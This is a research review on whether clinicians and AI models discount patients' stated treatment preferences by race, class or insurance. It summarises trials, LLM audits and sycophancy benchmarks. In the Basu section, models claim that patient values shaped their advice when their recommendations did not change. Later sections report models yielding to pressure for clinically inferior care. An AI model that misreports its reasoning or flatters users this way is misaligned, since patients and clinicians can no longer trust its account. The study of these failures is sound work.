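*The Influence of Patient Race and Activation on Pain Management* (Shields, Griggs and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial with 181 visits to 96 physicians. Physicians prescribed an opioid in 71% of visits, and the dose was adequate by the researchers' standard in only 38%. Neither the patient's race nor assertiveness had a statistically significant effect on whether the patient got an opioid or how much. Assertiveness did lead physicians to explore the patient's pain more thoroughly, by a little under half a standard deviation, with no sign that this effect depended on race.

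To test for a discount, Shields and colleagues compared how much assertiveness multiplied the odds of getting an opioid for Black patients and for white patients. They estimated that the factor for Black patients was 1.38 times the factor for white patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 7.26. A ratio below 1 would mean that assertiveness helped Black patients less. The trial found no interaction between race and assertiveness, but it could not rule out that the factor for Black patients was about a quarter of the factor for white patients, or seven times as large.

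The imprecision comes partly from an ethical choice to assign each physician two actors of the same race. The team did not want to identify any individual physician as treating Black and white patients differently. Each of the 85 physicians who completed both visits saw one typical and one activated patient. To measure differences by race, the team therefore had to compare different physicians, whose prescribing habits vary for many other reasons.

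The team also did an unplanned analysis of oncologists and primary care physicians separately. Among oncologists, the odds of prescribing an opioid to a Black patient were about a quarter of the odds for a white patient (odds ratio 0.24, confidence interval 0.07 to 0.81), and the odds for an assertive patient were about four times the odds for a typical one. Primary care physicians showed neither effect. Unplanned comparisons are more likely to produce chance findings, and it is unclear from this one whether assertiveness helped the oncologists' Black and white patients equally.

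Fiscella, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Is physician implicit bias associated with differences in care by patient race*, reanalysed the trial to see whether the average difference between Black and white patients was near zero because physicians differed in opposite directions. After the visits, most of the physicians took an Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people pair faces of different races with good or bad words. Those who scored higher for bias prescribed opioids more often to white patients and slightly less often to Black patients, and the pattern reversed among those who scored lower. These differences partly cancel out when the two groups are pooled.

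This finding is tentative because the researchers had not validated their version of the test, which they had adapted to include faces in pain, and because the confidence interval printed beside the main result does not fit the estimate. They also studied how the effect of race varied with physicians' bias scores, and did not test whether biased physicians gave less weight to Black patients' requests. Still, opposing effects could cancel out in any test that averages over many decision-makers, whether doctors or language models.

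### Wishes near the end of life

Simulated emergencies let researchers hold both the patient's wishes and the illness constant. In one such trial, 33 hospital physicians in Pittsburgh each treated a Black and a white simulated patient with end-stage cancer and dangerously low oxygen. They asked about intubation (inserting a breathing tube) in 28 of 32 cases for each race. They intubated 5 of the Black patients and 4 of the white patients, and moved 16 Black patients and 19 white patients to comfort care alone. Chance could easily produce differences of this size.

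The same physicians thought that 43% of Black patients like these would accept a ventilator for one more week of life, compared with 34% of white patients. A physician with that belief might make the wrong choice for a Black patient who cannot speak. In this study physicians could ask patients what they wanted, and usually did, which may be why the belief had no visible effect on treatment.

*Racial disparities in the outcomes of communication on medical care* (2010) followed 71 Black and 261 white patients with advanced cancer. Similar shares of Black and white patients (35.3% and 38.4%) had discussed the end of life with a doctor, but 19.7% of the Black patients received life-prolonging care near death, compared with 6.9% of the white patients. Black patients with a do-not-resuscitate order, which tells staff not to try to restart a patient's heart or breathing, were no less likely to receive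 life-prolonging care than Black patients without one.

That last comparison depends on very few people. The 19.7% amounts to 14 Black patients, some with an order and some without. The adjusted odds ratio of 1.57 suggests that patients with orders received more life-prolonging care, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (P = 0.58). The orders may have protected patients, but the group was too small to show it.

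A related study covered 68 Black and 234 white patients with advanced cancer, who died on average three and a half months after their first interview. It probably shares many patients with the first study, so it is not independent confirmation. According to Dana-Farber's *Black cancer patients less likely than whites to receive the end-of-life care*, none of the white patients who reported a do-not-resuscitate order received intensive care in the last week of life, while some Black patients with orders did. Among patients who wanted aggressive care, white patients were three times more likely than Black patients to receive it.

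Black patients who wanted less aggressive treatment sometimes got more, and those who wanted more aggressive treatment often got less. Lower responsiveness to Black patients' preferences would produce this pattern. If hospitals had given Black patients more aggressive treatment whatever they said, Black patients who wanted it should have been at least as likely as white patients to get it. Holly Prigerson, the study's senior author, said that "the disparity was in the effect of treatment preferences on care received", and added that doctors had not ignored Black patients' preferences.

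Care can follow one group's wishes less closely even if no doctor heard a wish and gave it less weight. Dana-Farber describes orders that got lost when a new person took over from the friend or relative caring for the patient, or when the patient arrived at an unfamiliar hospital. Without the paperwork, doctors who had to decide quickly felt obliged to do everything possible. Such failures may well be unjust if they happen more often to Black patients, but the remedy would be better records rather than less prejudiced doctors. The wishes were also not assigned at random. Patients who complete an order may differ from others in how ill they are, where they receive care and who speaks for them, and some may have changed their minds between the interview and their death.

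Larger datasets usually don't include patients' wishes. *End-of-Life Care for Older Adults With Dementia by Race and Ethnicity* used records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Black and Hispanic patients were more likely than white patients to receive counselling about their future care, yet their care at the end of life was more intensive. The gap barely narrowed among patients of the same physician, so differences between physicians do not explain most of it. Cultural values and preferences may contribute, according to the study. If so, some of the gap could reflect doctors following patients' wishes, but it is impossible to tell how much without a record of those wishes.

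Pain News Network's *Poor Pain Treatment in ER Raises Risk of Opioid Misuse Later* reports that 21.8% of Black patients and 15% of white patients left the emergency department with an unmet preference for opioids. This finding has the same problem, because the difference could mean that doctors refused Black patients more often or that a larger share of Black patients wanted opioids.

### How clinicians answer a family's wishes

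*Racial Differences in Shared Decision-Making About Critical Illness* (Ashana, Welsh and colleagues, 2024) analysed recordings of 39 meetings between intensive care clinicians and the families of patients on ventilators, 20 with Black caregivers and 19 with white caregivers. Clinicians tended to challenge Black caregivers who wanted treatment aimed at recovery, and to support white caregivers who wanted the same.

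In one meeting, a Black man said he and his relatives worked in the medical field, had cared for a grandfather until he died at 104, and would split the day into 12-hour shifts to look after his mother. The clinician said he appreciated that, then talked about the mother's likely quality of life and said more than half of people this sick do not get better. In another meeting, a white woman said nobody was going to give up on the patient and joked that he would soon be cursing at her again. The clinician agreed and invited her to bring him back to visit when that happened.

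The two groups of patients were about equally ill on standard scores, and at least three-quarters of each left hospital alive. The analysts did not know the caregivers' race while coding the transcripts, which made them less likely to see only what they expected, but they learned it before comparing the groups. Thirty-nine meetings are too few to establish how common the pattern is, and a frank warning may be right for one patient and wrong for another. It is also unclear whether the clinicians were too discouraging to the Black families or spared the white families a warning they needed to hear.

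### Why access to an appointment is a different question

None of these experiments varied the patient's insurance. In the trial with actors, a contact at each practice helped the researchers avoid insurance problems. The experiments therefore provide evidence on how clinicians respond to race, but none to compare with the case of the two cancer patients whose records differ only in the payer field.

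Researchers can study how insurance affects access to care by having callers phone clinics and request an appointment for the same symptoms while naming different coverage. These calls test whether a clinic will see the patient, but the receptionist usually decides that before anyone has asked what the patient wants from treatment. A clinic may turn away Medicaid patients because the programme pays less than private insurers, without doubting anything they say. And a clinic that accepts Medicaid patients could still give their wishes less weight during the appointment.

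An audit of how clinicians respond to patients' stated preferences would have to include the consultation itself, using actors who differ both in their insurance coverage and in whether they state a preference. This would be expensive and hard to arrange. In 2021, Fiscella and colleagues knew of no real-world experiments with Black and white standardised patients apart from their own trial and audits of new appointments.

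### Why the findings conflict

The findings conflict partly because the studies compare different kinds of speech. The filmed patient mentioned a drug that had worked, the challenging patient made demands, and the activated patient mostly asked questions. A do-not-resuscitate order is a refusal, which clinicians should follow. Clinicians could treat Black and white patients who ask for Celebrex alike and still fail to honour a Black patient's refusal of resuscitation.

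How much discretion the doctor has may matter too. Shields and colleagues suggest that race had little effect on prescribing in their trial because physicians broadly agree that pain from advanced cancer calls for opioids. Chronic back pain leaves more to the doctor's judgement, and race did change the effect of a patient's words in the written case about back pain. Discretion cannot be the whole explanation, since prescribing opioids for sciatica is also a matter of judgement and the filmed experiment found no effect of race there. But it is a reason to test close decisions, where a small difference in the weight given to a preference could change the outcome.

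The results differ most sharply between the experiments and the studies of dying patients, probably because the experiments leave out most of the steps between a wish and an outcome. In a vignette, the person deciding always learns the patient's wish and makes one decision immediately. In a hospital, somebody has to ask about the wish, write it down and pass it on, and a doctor who has never met the patient may have to act on it months later at night. A difference by race can arise at any of these steps, even if every doctor who hears the wish directly gives it full weight.

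Scripts also stop patients from reacting to the doctor. The Cullman Times' *Doctors’ body language may convey racial bias* describes research suggesting that doctors' body language around seriously ill Black patients may lead those patients to choose life-prolonging treatment more often. Amber Barnato, a physician quoted in the article, says that in community surveys Black people are only slightly more likely than white people to want such treatment. If a doctor's manner helps produce the wish, a study that begins with the stated wish can't detect that influence.

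Real patients also rarely state their wishes as plainly as an actor with a script. *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, a review of research on medical conversations, concludes that patients more often influence treatment indirectly, for example by how they describe the problem, and that clinicians and researchers are more likely to miss this influence. Doctors who know a patient well may pick up such hints. In the filmed experiment, 13 of the 50 physicians who doubted or rejected drug-seeking said that their judgement depended on knowing the patient. The researchers had told them to imagine an established patient, but they saw only a five-minute film of a stranger.

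## How far a stated preference moves an AI recommendation

An AI advisor can give some patients' preferences less weight than others' only if stated preferences affect its advice. Basu provides the most direct measurement of how far they do. The four models tested changed their recommendations by different amounts, and for some preferences not at all, yet they almost always reported that the patient's wishes had influenced them.

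### Basu's experiment and its measures

Basu started with 98,759 notes that community health workers, pharmacists and care coordinators had written about Medicaid patients. Software searched the notes for phrases such as "side effect" and "patient declined", which suggest a decision that depends on what the patient wants, and turned some of the notes into 22 short vignettes. The experiment used two of these vignettes, one about a cancer patient on chemotherapy who had no primary care and the other about a patient with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

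Each vignette ended either with a note that the patient had stated no preference or with one of twelve quoted preferences. The preferences came in opposing pairs, such as comfort versus a longer life, or the safest option versus a willingness to take risks. Two vignettes, thirteen endings and four models gave 104 trials, each run once. The model had to recommend a treatment and score its aggressiveness from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). It also had to answer true or false on whether it had acknowledged the patient's values and whether those values had influenced the recommendation.

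Basu's "default value orientation" is the model's average score when the patient states no preference. The "value sensitivity index" measures how far a preference moves the score away from that default:

sensitivity = |score with the preference − default score| ÷ 4

Four points is the distance from one end of the scale to the other, so the result lies between 0 and 1. The index ignores direction, and a model that became more aggressive when the patient asked for comfort would still score well. The "directional concordance rate" covers direction. For eight of the twelve preferences, Basu predicted whether the score should rise or fall:

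concordance = number of these preferences that moved the score as predicted ÷ 8

The other four, such as wanting to hear all the options, should change how many options the model presents or how complicated the treatment is, not how aggressive it is. Finally, the "value acknowledgement rate" uses the model's own true-or-false answers:

acknowledgement = answers marked "acknowledged" ÷ all answers to patients who stated a preference

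When the patient said that quality of life matters more than length of life, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from its default of 3 to 1 in both cases. The score moved by |1 − 3| = 2 points, so the sensitivity is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. Basu predicted a fall, so the preference counts towards concordance. Gemini 3 Pro's score stayed at its default of 2 in both cases, so its sensitivity to this preference is 0 and the preference counts as a miss.

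### Which preferences moved which models

| Model | Default score | Average sensitivity | Average movement in points | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.274 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.177 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.156 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.130 | 0.5 | 0.625 |

The text of Basu's paper mistakenly describes these movements of 0.5 to 1.1 points as 3% to 7% of the maximum possible shift. The maximum is 4 points, so the correct range is about 13% to 27%. Dividing by 4 twice produces the smaller figures. The models were modestly responsive to stated preferences.

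Eight predictions for each of four models make 32 combinations. Seven of these were misses, and in six of the seven the score did not change in either case.

Wanting a longer life or being willing to take risks moved the score most, by an average of 1.4 points. Wanting the safest option moved it 1.1 points and wanting comfort 0.9. Asking for a lower-cost option had the least effect of the eight preferences with a predicted direction. It moved the score a quarter of a point, and it did not move Claude's or Gemini's at all. Poor and uninsured patients are probably the most likely to ask for this, so a model could serve them worse than others just by responding weakly to that request. But a cheaper drug can be just as aggressive as an expensive one, so a model could honour the request without changing its score.

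How far a score can move also depends on where it starts. Claude and Gemini began at 2, so a request for comfort could lower their scores by only one point, while a request for longer life could raise them by three. Both scores moved two points on average for longer life and half a point or less for comfort. DeepSeek began at 3, so its score could fall by two points. Gemini's score did not move for the patient who wanted comfort, perhaps only because its default was already close to what the patient wanted.

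Two vignettes are also too few to rank the models. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of models that agree with users' mistaken medical claims, found that agreement depended more on the question than on the model. In long conversations, the odds of agreement were about 16 times as high for a question that tended to elicit agreement as for an average question, while the equivalent figure for a model was 5.6. If responsiveness to preferences varies in the same way, another pair of vignettes could easily put Basu's models in a different order.

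The scores may be unreliable because each model graded its own recommendations and no clinician checked that a treatment scored 2 was really gentler than one scored 3. The statistical tests add little because they compared each preference with "I trust your judgment" rather than with no stated preference. The paper lists the effect of wanting comfort among those that passed its corrected significance threshold, but that effect's P value of 0.002 narrowly missed the threshold.

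### Acknowledging a wish without acting on it

All four models marked the patient's values as acknowledged in every trial with a stated preference and a readable answer. Three also reported in every such trial that the values had influenced the recommendation. DeepSeek reported this in 95% of them, although its recommendations moved more than any other model's. In all six combinations where the score was predicted to move but did not, the model reported that the patient's values had influenced its advice.

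Basu interprets this as a gap between the models' stated reasoning and their recommendations. The prompt probably widened it. It instructed the models to take any stated preferences and "integrate them explicitly into your reasoning", then asked whether they had done so. A model may have answered "true" only because the instructions called for it. A recommendation can also change in ways that a five-point score misses, for instance by adding a conversation about goals. Still, a clinician could not have used the true-or-false answers to distinguish trials in which the score moved two points from trials in which it did not move.

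The aneurysm study, *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, found a similar result without any such form. When patients said they were anxious about leaving the aneurysm untreated, Gemini acknowledged the anxiety at the start of 91% of its answers. But it still recommended leaving the aneurysm alone in 41 of the 67 cases, compared with 42 when the same patients expressed no emotion. Across all models and changes of framing, between 78% and 97% of definite recommendations stayed the same. Anxiety is only a rough substitute for a preference, so some of this stability may be good judgement.

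In *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, rheumatologists rated most of the model's outputs acceptable in acknowledging what patients had said, but their agreement with its treatment recommendations was low. The rheumatologists also disagreed with each other, so the low agreement may partly reflect a choice on which good doctors differ.

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that avoids several of Basu's weaknesses. The researchers wrote 50 dilemmas in which two treatments were both medically reasonable and the patient's or family's wishes were known. Twelve models each chose between the treatments ten times per case, so the results did not depend on scores that the models gave themselves. The models' explanations covered most of the values on both sides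 (an average of 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the models nearly always repeated the same choice, even in cases that divided a panel of 25 physicians.

To test whether the content of the values mattered, the team reversed the phrases expressing them in cases given to three models, so that, for example, a patient who had preferred one treatment now preferred the other. The models departed from their usual choice in 23% of these trials, compared with 3% when the team reran the original text and less than 9% when it changed the wording but not the meaning. This difference is well above random variation, so the models do respond to what patients and families want, but they kept their usual choice in more than three-quarters of the reversed trials. It is unclear how often a good doctor would have chosen differently, because some of the reversed phrases concerned values other than the patient's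 wishes and no physicians saw the reversed cases.

Chandak and colleagues also used each model's choices to estimate how much weight it gave to four principles of medical ethics. GPT-5.2 gave 6.1% of the weight to autonomy, which here means respecting the patient's wishes, while the physicians as a group gave it 43.7%. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave it 12.0%. These percentages depend on judgements about which treatment serves which principle, and when other physicians repeated those judgements, only half of the models kept the same top principle. Gemini 3 Pro gave autonomy more weight than any other model (31.2%) but was the least sensitive of Basu's four models, so a model's rank on one of these tests is a poor guide to its rank on the other.

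A model's statements about its own priorities can also mislead. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that the trade-offs inferred from a model's choices described its later actions much better than the preferences it stated. If a test for whether a model discounts patients' preferences relied on the model acknowledging them, every patient in Basu's study would appear to have had their preferences fully considered.

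A good advisor should sometimes acknowledge a view without giving way to it. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) studied replies to people who had asked strangers online whether they were in the wrong. A model rewrote critical replies to engage more considerately with the person's perspective, and 97.9% of the rewritten replies kept the original verdict. Isley and colleagues consider this combination of consideration and independence ideal. A person's wish to be in the right isn't evidence that they are. A patient's wish for fewer side effects, however, is a reason to choose a different treatment, and an advisor that acknowledges it warmly but doesn't change its recommendation may have failed the patient.

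### Six changes to the prompt

Basu then tried to make GPT-5.2 more responsive by changing the prompt, using only the case of the patient with chest discomfort. Testing six changes with thirteen endings each added 78 trials.

| Change to the prompt | Sensitivity | Concordance | Scores that differed from the original, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original prompt) | 0.167 | 0.500 | – |
| List the patient's values before recommending | 0.146 | 0.500 | 2 |
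| Rate each treatment against several criteria | 0.229 | 0.625 | 5 |
| Explain what would change if the patient wanted the opposite | 0.229 | 0.500 | 2 |
| Give examples of how values should shift advice | 0.229 | 0.500 | 5 |
| Have a second prompt audit the recommendation | 0.167 | 0.500 | 2 |
| Report the model's own default leanings first | 0.229 | 0.625 | 5 |

None of the changes had a statistically significant effect, and the largest improvement in concordance amounts to one more preference out of eight. That improvement may mean little. The audit shows that the second prompt's comments never went back to the model, so this version in effect reran the original prompt. Two of the 13 scores still differed, although Basu had used the setting that should make answers most repeatable. Two of the other changes altered no more scores than this accidental rerun.

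The examples stated that patients who put quality of life first should get less aggressive care, yet concordance stayed at four out of eight. Asking the model to list the patient's values moved its recommendations slightly less than the original prompt did. These results come from one case and one model, so they cannot show that prompting fails in general, but they do not support the idea that making a model spell out a patient's wish will make it act on it.

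Models can change their priorities much more when an instruction makes a value the goal of the task. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), instructing models, including GPT-5.2, to favour a particular value moved it to first place in all 20 combinations of model and value, even for values that the models normally ranked low, such as power. Models have to weigh a patient's stated preference against the clinical facts and their other instructions, so we should expect it to have a smaller effect. But the models in Basu's study may still be capable of larger changes than the small ones it found.

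### When a model moves too far

DeepSeek had the highest sensitivity and perfect concordance, but that does not make it the best advisor. When the patient with chest discomfort asked for fewer side effects, DeepSeek's recommendation dropped to the most conservative score on the scale, and no clinician judged whether that was safe. The sensitivity index has no target value, so it cannot show whether the model gave the preference too much weight.

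Researchers call a model sycophantic when it goes along with the user at the expense of a sound answer. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,425 emergency visits, each ten exchanges long, in which a patient pressed for a brain scan, antibiotics or opioids that guidelines advised against. Of the 19 models tested, Mistral Medium 3.1 gave in every time and two never did. GPT-5 always refused the antibiotics and opioids but agreed to the scan in 52% of visits, perhaps because the harms of an unnecessary scan are less obvious.

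Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the two models that never gave in to pressure for useless treatment. Basu also tested it and found that its recommendations moved in the predicted direction for six of the eight preferences. The prompts and cases were different, but the two results suggest that a model can resist such pressure and still respond to what patients value.

Repeating a preference over several turns can change a model's advice more than stating it once. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, built 450 cases from clinical guidelines for older adults, children and animals. When the user kept asking for a clinically inferior option over five turns, initially sound advice became inappropriate in a larger share of cases than when the user stated no preference. The increase ranged from 10.0 to 51.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Claude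 Sonnet 5 had given inappropriate advice in 7.1% of cases by its first reply, 42.0% by its second and 70.2% by its fifth. A test like Basu's, with one prompt and one reply, would miss most of that increase.

The size of the effect is uncertain because another language model judged the advice. In a smaller set of conversations that two medical trainees also reviewed, the trainees' ratings showed increases of 20.0 and 16.7 points, compared with 46.7 from the model's ratings. The benchmark may also count it as a failure when the advisor accepts an older patient's informed refusal of recommended care. In one example, Claude Sonnet 5 kept its objections to acid-suppressing medicine for a baby who was spitting up but offered it anyway, which is the reverse of the usual gap between words and action.

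Mishra and colleagues also varied who stated the preference. In 112 of the cases about older adults, either the patient or the patient's adult child asked for the same inferior option. The request raised the rate of inappropriate advice by 35.4 points when it came from the patient and 33.4 when it came from the child, a difference that could easily be chance. This design can test for a discount based on who is speaking, but the speakers differed in their relationship to the patient, not in race, class or insurance. When the child made the request, the replies also seldom included an attempt to find out what the patient wanted. Such attempts appeared in 12.6% of the replies where the advice first became inappropriate and in 17.5% of the final replies where it stayed sound.

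A speaker's profession seems to matter. In *Why LLMs Give In*, the odds that a model would wrongly agree were 2.62 times as high when the user was described as a physician as when the user was described as a layperson. Physicians usually know more medicine, which is some reason to defer to them on facts, though not when they are wrong. But their expertise is no reason to give their wishes about their own care more weight than anyone else's.

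How far a stated preference should move the advice depends on what the patient is asking for. A patient who wants comfort is stating a goal, which should help decide between medically reasonable treatments. A patient who demands antibiotics for a viral infection is choosing a means, and because antibiotics will not help them get better, the demand should hardly move the advice. If a model recommended the antibiotics to a privately insured patient but refused them to a patient on Medicaid, it would have treated the two unequally, but the patient on Medicaid would have received the better advice.

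## What race, class and insurance cues do to AI advice

Audits of identity cues in AI advice seem to conflict, but their results are easier to reconcile after separating race from income and checking how each study signalled identity. The largest medical audit found that models changed their recommendations for emergency patients according to race, housing and income. Two audits from late 2026, one on pain and the other on hiring, lending and triage, found no effect of race that remained significant after correction for all their planned or reported comparisons. None of the three varied what the person wanted, so they measure the effect of identity on the default recommendation.

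### How identity reaches a model

A prompt or a medical record can state identity outright, as when a case begins with "a 38-year-old Black woman", but the cues are often indirect. A name can suggest race, gender and class. Dialect, word choice and the subjects a person raised earlier in the conversation can suggest race, region and education. An occupation or a mention of homelessness suggests income, and the payer field in a medical record shows the patient's insurance. Some AI advisors also store notes about a user and add them to later conversations, so a past mention of losing insurance may be included in the model's input when the person asks about a sore knee months later.

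Most of these cues bring other information with them, which makes their effects harder to interpret.

| Cue | Example | What else may change with it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | "Black woman" | Very little, though the model may recognise a test |
| Name | Lakisha Washington | Impressions of class, age and region |
| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss" | The grammar and formality of the request |
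| Earlier conversation | Questions about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric power | Topic, length and tone |
| Occupation | Truck driver or sales representative | Physical demands of the job, chances of taking time off |
| Housing | No permanent home | Where the patient can recover and how a clinic can reach them |
| Payer field | Uninsured | What the patient can afford |
| Stored memory | A note that the user's name is Tyrone | Depends on the cue in the note |

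When two patients express the same wish in different dialects, their wording differs, so a difference in the advice could come from the wording rather than from the AI giving one patient's preference less weight. A researcher could avoid this problem by putting the dialect in an earlier message and using the same sentence to state the preference.

### Different cues for the same group

Researchers usually choose one cue, often a name, and treat the result as the model's behaviour towards the whole group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether the choice of cue changes the result. They sent three models 14.8 million prompts asking for advice about health, salaries and the law. The prompts signalled that the user was Black or white, and male or female, through a label, a first name,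 a dialect or a previous conversation. The right answers did not depend on race or gender. In one prompt, the user has had unexplained weight loss for two days and asks whether to go to the doctor.

For each question, the team measured how far a cue shifted the model's answer from the one it gave without a cue. They then correlated the shifts from different cues, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Different lists of Black names produced almost the same shifts (0.99), and names and labels produced fairly similar ones (0.84). The shifts from dialect matched those from the other cues much less closely (0.49 on average).

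The shifts for Black and white users were nearly identical when the prompts used the same type of cue (0.98). The shifts for users of the same race were less alike when the prompts used different types of cue (0.66). So the type of cue affected the answers more than race did. This may be partly because a cue changes the prompt in ways unrelated to race. For example, a stored note that the user is called Tyrone adds a name and a line of text, and so does a note with a white name.

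Which group a model appeared to favour also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three subjects, at least one cue showed better outcomes for Black users while another showed worse outcomes, by more than chance would explain. A researcher who used a single cue would have found a racial difference in the opposite direction from the majority of cues 32.4% of the time. The majority can be wrong, but a finding that depends on the cue is weak evidence that a model favours one race.

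One reason for the disagreement is that models often don't infer a user's race from the cue. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 answered Black for 99.3% of users with an explicit label, 8.6% to 35.6% of users with Black names (depending on the list of names), 9.7% of users writing in dialect, and fewer than 2% of users whose only cue was a previous conversation. An audit based on names may therefore find no difference because the model didn't infer race from the names.

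A cue can also change a model's advice when the model does not connect it to race. OLMo 2, a smaller open model, never guessed that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other two models' advice. The prompt's reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations, though often only slightly. Reading level may matter for class as well as race, because people with less schooling may write more simply, but Tonneau and colleagues did not test class or insurance.

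### Real conversations as a cue

Most of those cues were artificial additions to a prompt. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used only what real people had written. They took 8,011 conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people whose age, gender, ethnicity and other details were on record. They added the same question to the end of each conversation and compared the answers from two models, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.

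Llama 3's answers for Black and white users differed significantly on just under half of the 102 medical questions. Chance alone would produce such a difference on about 5%. Both models tended to advise non-white users to see a doctor more often than white users with the same symptoms, though users of mixed ethnicity received that advice less often. Older users also received it less often than younger ones.

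The effects extended beyond medicine:

- **Salaries:** The models recommended lower starting salaries to non-white users for the same job and qualifications. The largest average gap was just over $400.
- **Law:** Qwen 3 gave Black users legally favourable answers more often than white users, and gave them to users of mixed ethnicity less often.
- **Government benefits:** Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified, although gender had no bearing on eligibility.
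- **Politics:** On factual questions about subjects such as climate change, both models gave more conservative answers to Black users and more liberal ones to Hispanic users and women.

The title attributes these differences to the way people talk, but people also talked about different things. Many participants had instructions to discuss their values or something controversial, and some may have stated their identity outright. The vast majority of the Black participants came from Africa, so the results may not apply to Black Americans. Kearney and colleagues also selected the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain. Identity would probably change fewer answers to ordinary questions, though a patient choosing between two reasonable treatments may well be asking a question on which the model is uncertain.

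### The largest medical audit

The strongest evidence that a patient's identity changes medical advice from AI comes from *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, by Omar, Soffer and colleagues (preprint 2024, *Nature Medicine* 2025). Mount Sinai, which ran the study, describes the published version in a release titled *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* The team gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with different patient backgrounds and identical clinical details. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations about how urgent the case was, which tests to order, how to treat the patient and whether to evaluate their mental health.

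The models recommended advanced tests such as CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients. According to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, they also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, even when there was no clinical need. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups at six to seven times the usual rate, and that the patterns held in all nine models and remained after statistical correction.

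More care isn't always better, because unnecessary procedures carry medical risks and a psychiatric evaluation can be intrusive and stigmatising for a patient who came in with stomach pain. The difference in imaging doesn't show on its own whether the models ordered too few scans for poor patients or too many for rich ones, but in either case a patient's income should not determine whether a scan is medically useful.

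Instructions to the model helped but did not remove the problem. Prompting reduced bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o, according to UCSF.

### Audits that found little effect of race

Young and Matthews tested a narrower question with more recent models. Their main study covered 17 models in 24 configurations, which differed, for example, in whether a model's reasoning was on or off. The study used six pain cases prepared by the researchers. For most configurations, it also used 50 cases from Q-Pain, which a clinician wrote to test for bias in pain treatment. Some prompts stated the patient's race and sex, while others used a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and said whether they would prescribe an opioid.

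The researchers compared each of seven identities with a white man, making 1,386 comparisons. Of these, 25 were statistically significant before correction for multiple comparisons, but none were after correction across the whole study. On the 50 clinician-written cases, the largest difference in a pain rating was 0.17 points. This is good evidence that race and sex had almost no effect on the ratings.

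The evidence on opioids is weaker. For most of the clinician-written comparisons, the study could rule out a difference of more than ten percentage points in how often a model offered an opioid, but a smaller gap could still affect many patients. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on these cases offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so they could hardly have offered one more often to anyone else.

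Six differences remained significant under a less strict correction within a single configuration, and all six favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered opioids to Black patients about ten percentage points more often than to white men. The differences between models were much larger. Llama 3.2 recommended the higher opioid dose for the white man in 93% of its answers, compared with 6% for one version of Gemma 3. A patient's choice of AI advisor could therefore affect the advice much more than their race does.

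Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked a surprising result from an earlier study of charitable aid. In that study, models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on job applications, loan applications and emergency patients. The cases differed only in the names, which signalled race and gender. The researchers fixed their main test before collecting any data.

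None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models rated job applicants with Black names 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale than those with white names, about half the advantage in the aid study, but the difference was not significant after correction. Extra data ruled out a ranking penalty in hiring as large as the one in the aid study. A penalty that large remains possible for emergency patients, so the null result is least certain in the part of the study closest to medical advice.

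A third audit found small advantages for minority names, but the names belonged to doctors. Gillani and Baig (2026), in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, asked seven models to choose among five invented family doctors for a patient, so each doctor had a 20% chance on average. Black names raised a doctor's chance by 1.3 percentage points compared with white names, Hispanic names by 2.8 and South Asian names by 2.9. East Asian names made no clear difference. The models mentioned gender or ethnicity in no more than 0.03% of their stated reasons, so reading their explanations would not have revealed the effect.

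These advantages may come from particular names rather than the groups they signal, because different names for the same group also received significantly different results. In a small pilot with four Claude models, East Asian names did best and Black names did no better than white ones, but 50 choices per model are too few to establish a pattern. The audit also cannot show how an advisor treats minority patients, because a model that is slightly more likely to recommend a Black doctor could still give less weight to a Black patient's wishes.

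### Why the results differ

The audits conflict less about race than their headlines suggest. Omar and colleagues found that models recommended urgent care more often for Black patients, and Kearney's team found that models sent most non-white users to the doctor more often. In the pain study, the few differences that survived any correction also favoured Black patients. None of these results shows a model offering Black patients less care by default. The main disagreement is about how large the effects are and whether the extra care is good for the patient.

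The finding about scans concerns income, and the two audits that found no effect didn't vary income. A model could treat Black and white patients alike and still order fewer scans for poor patients.

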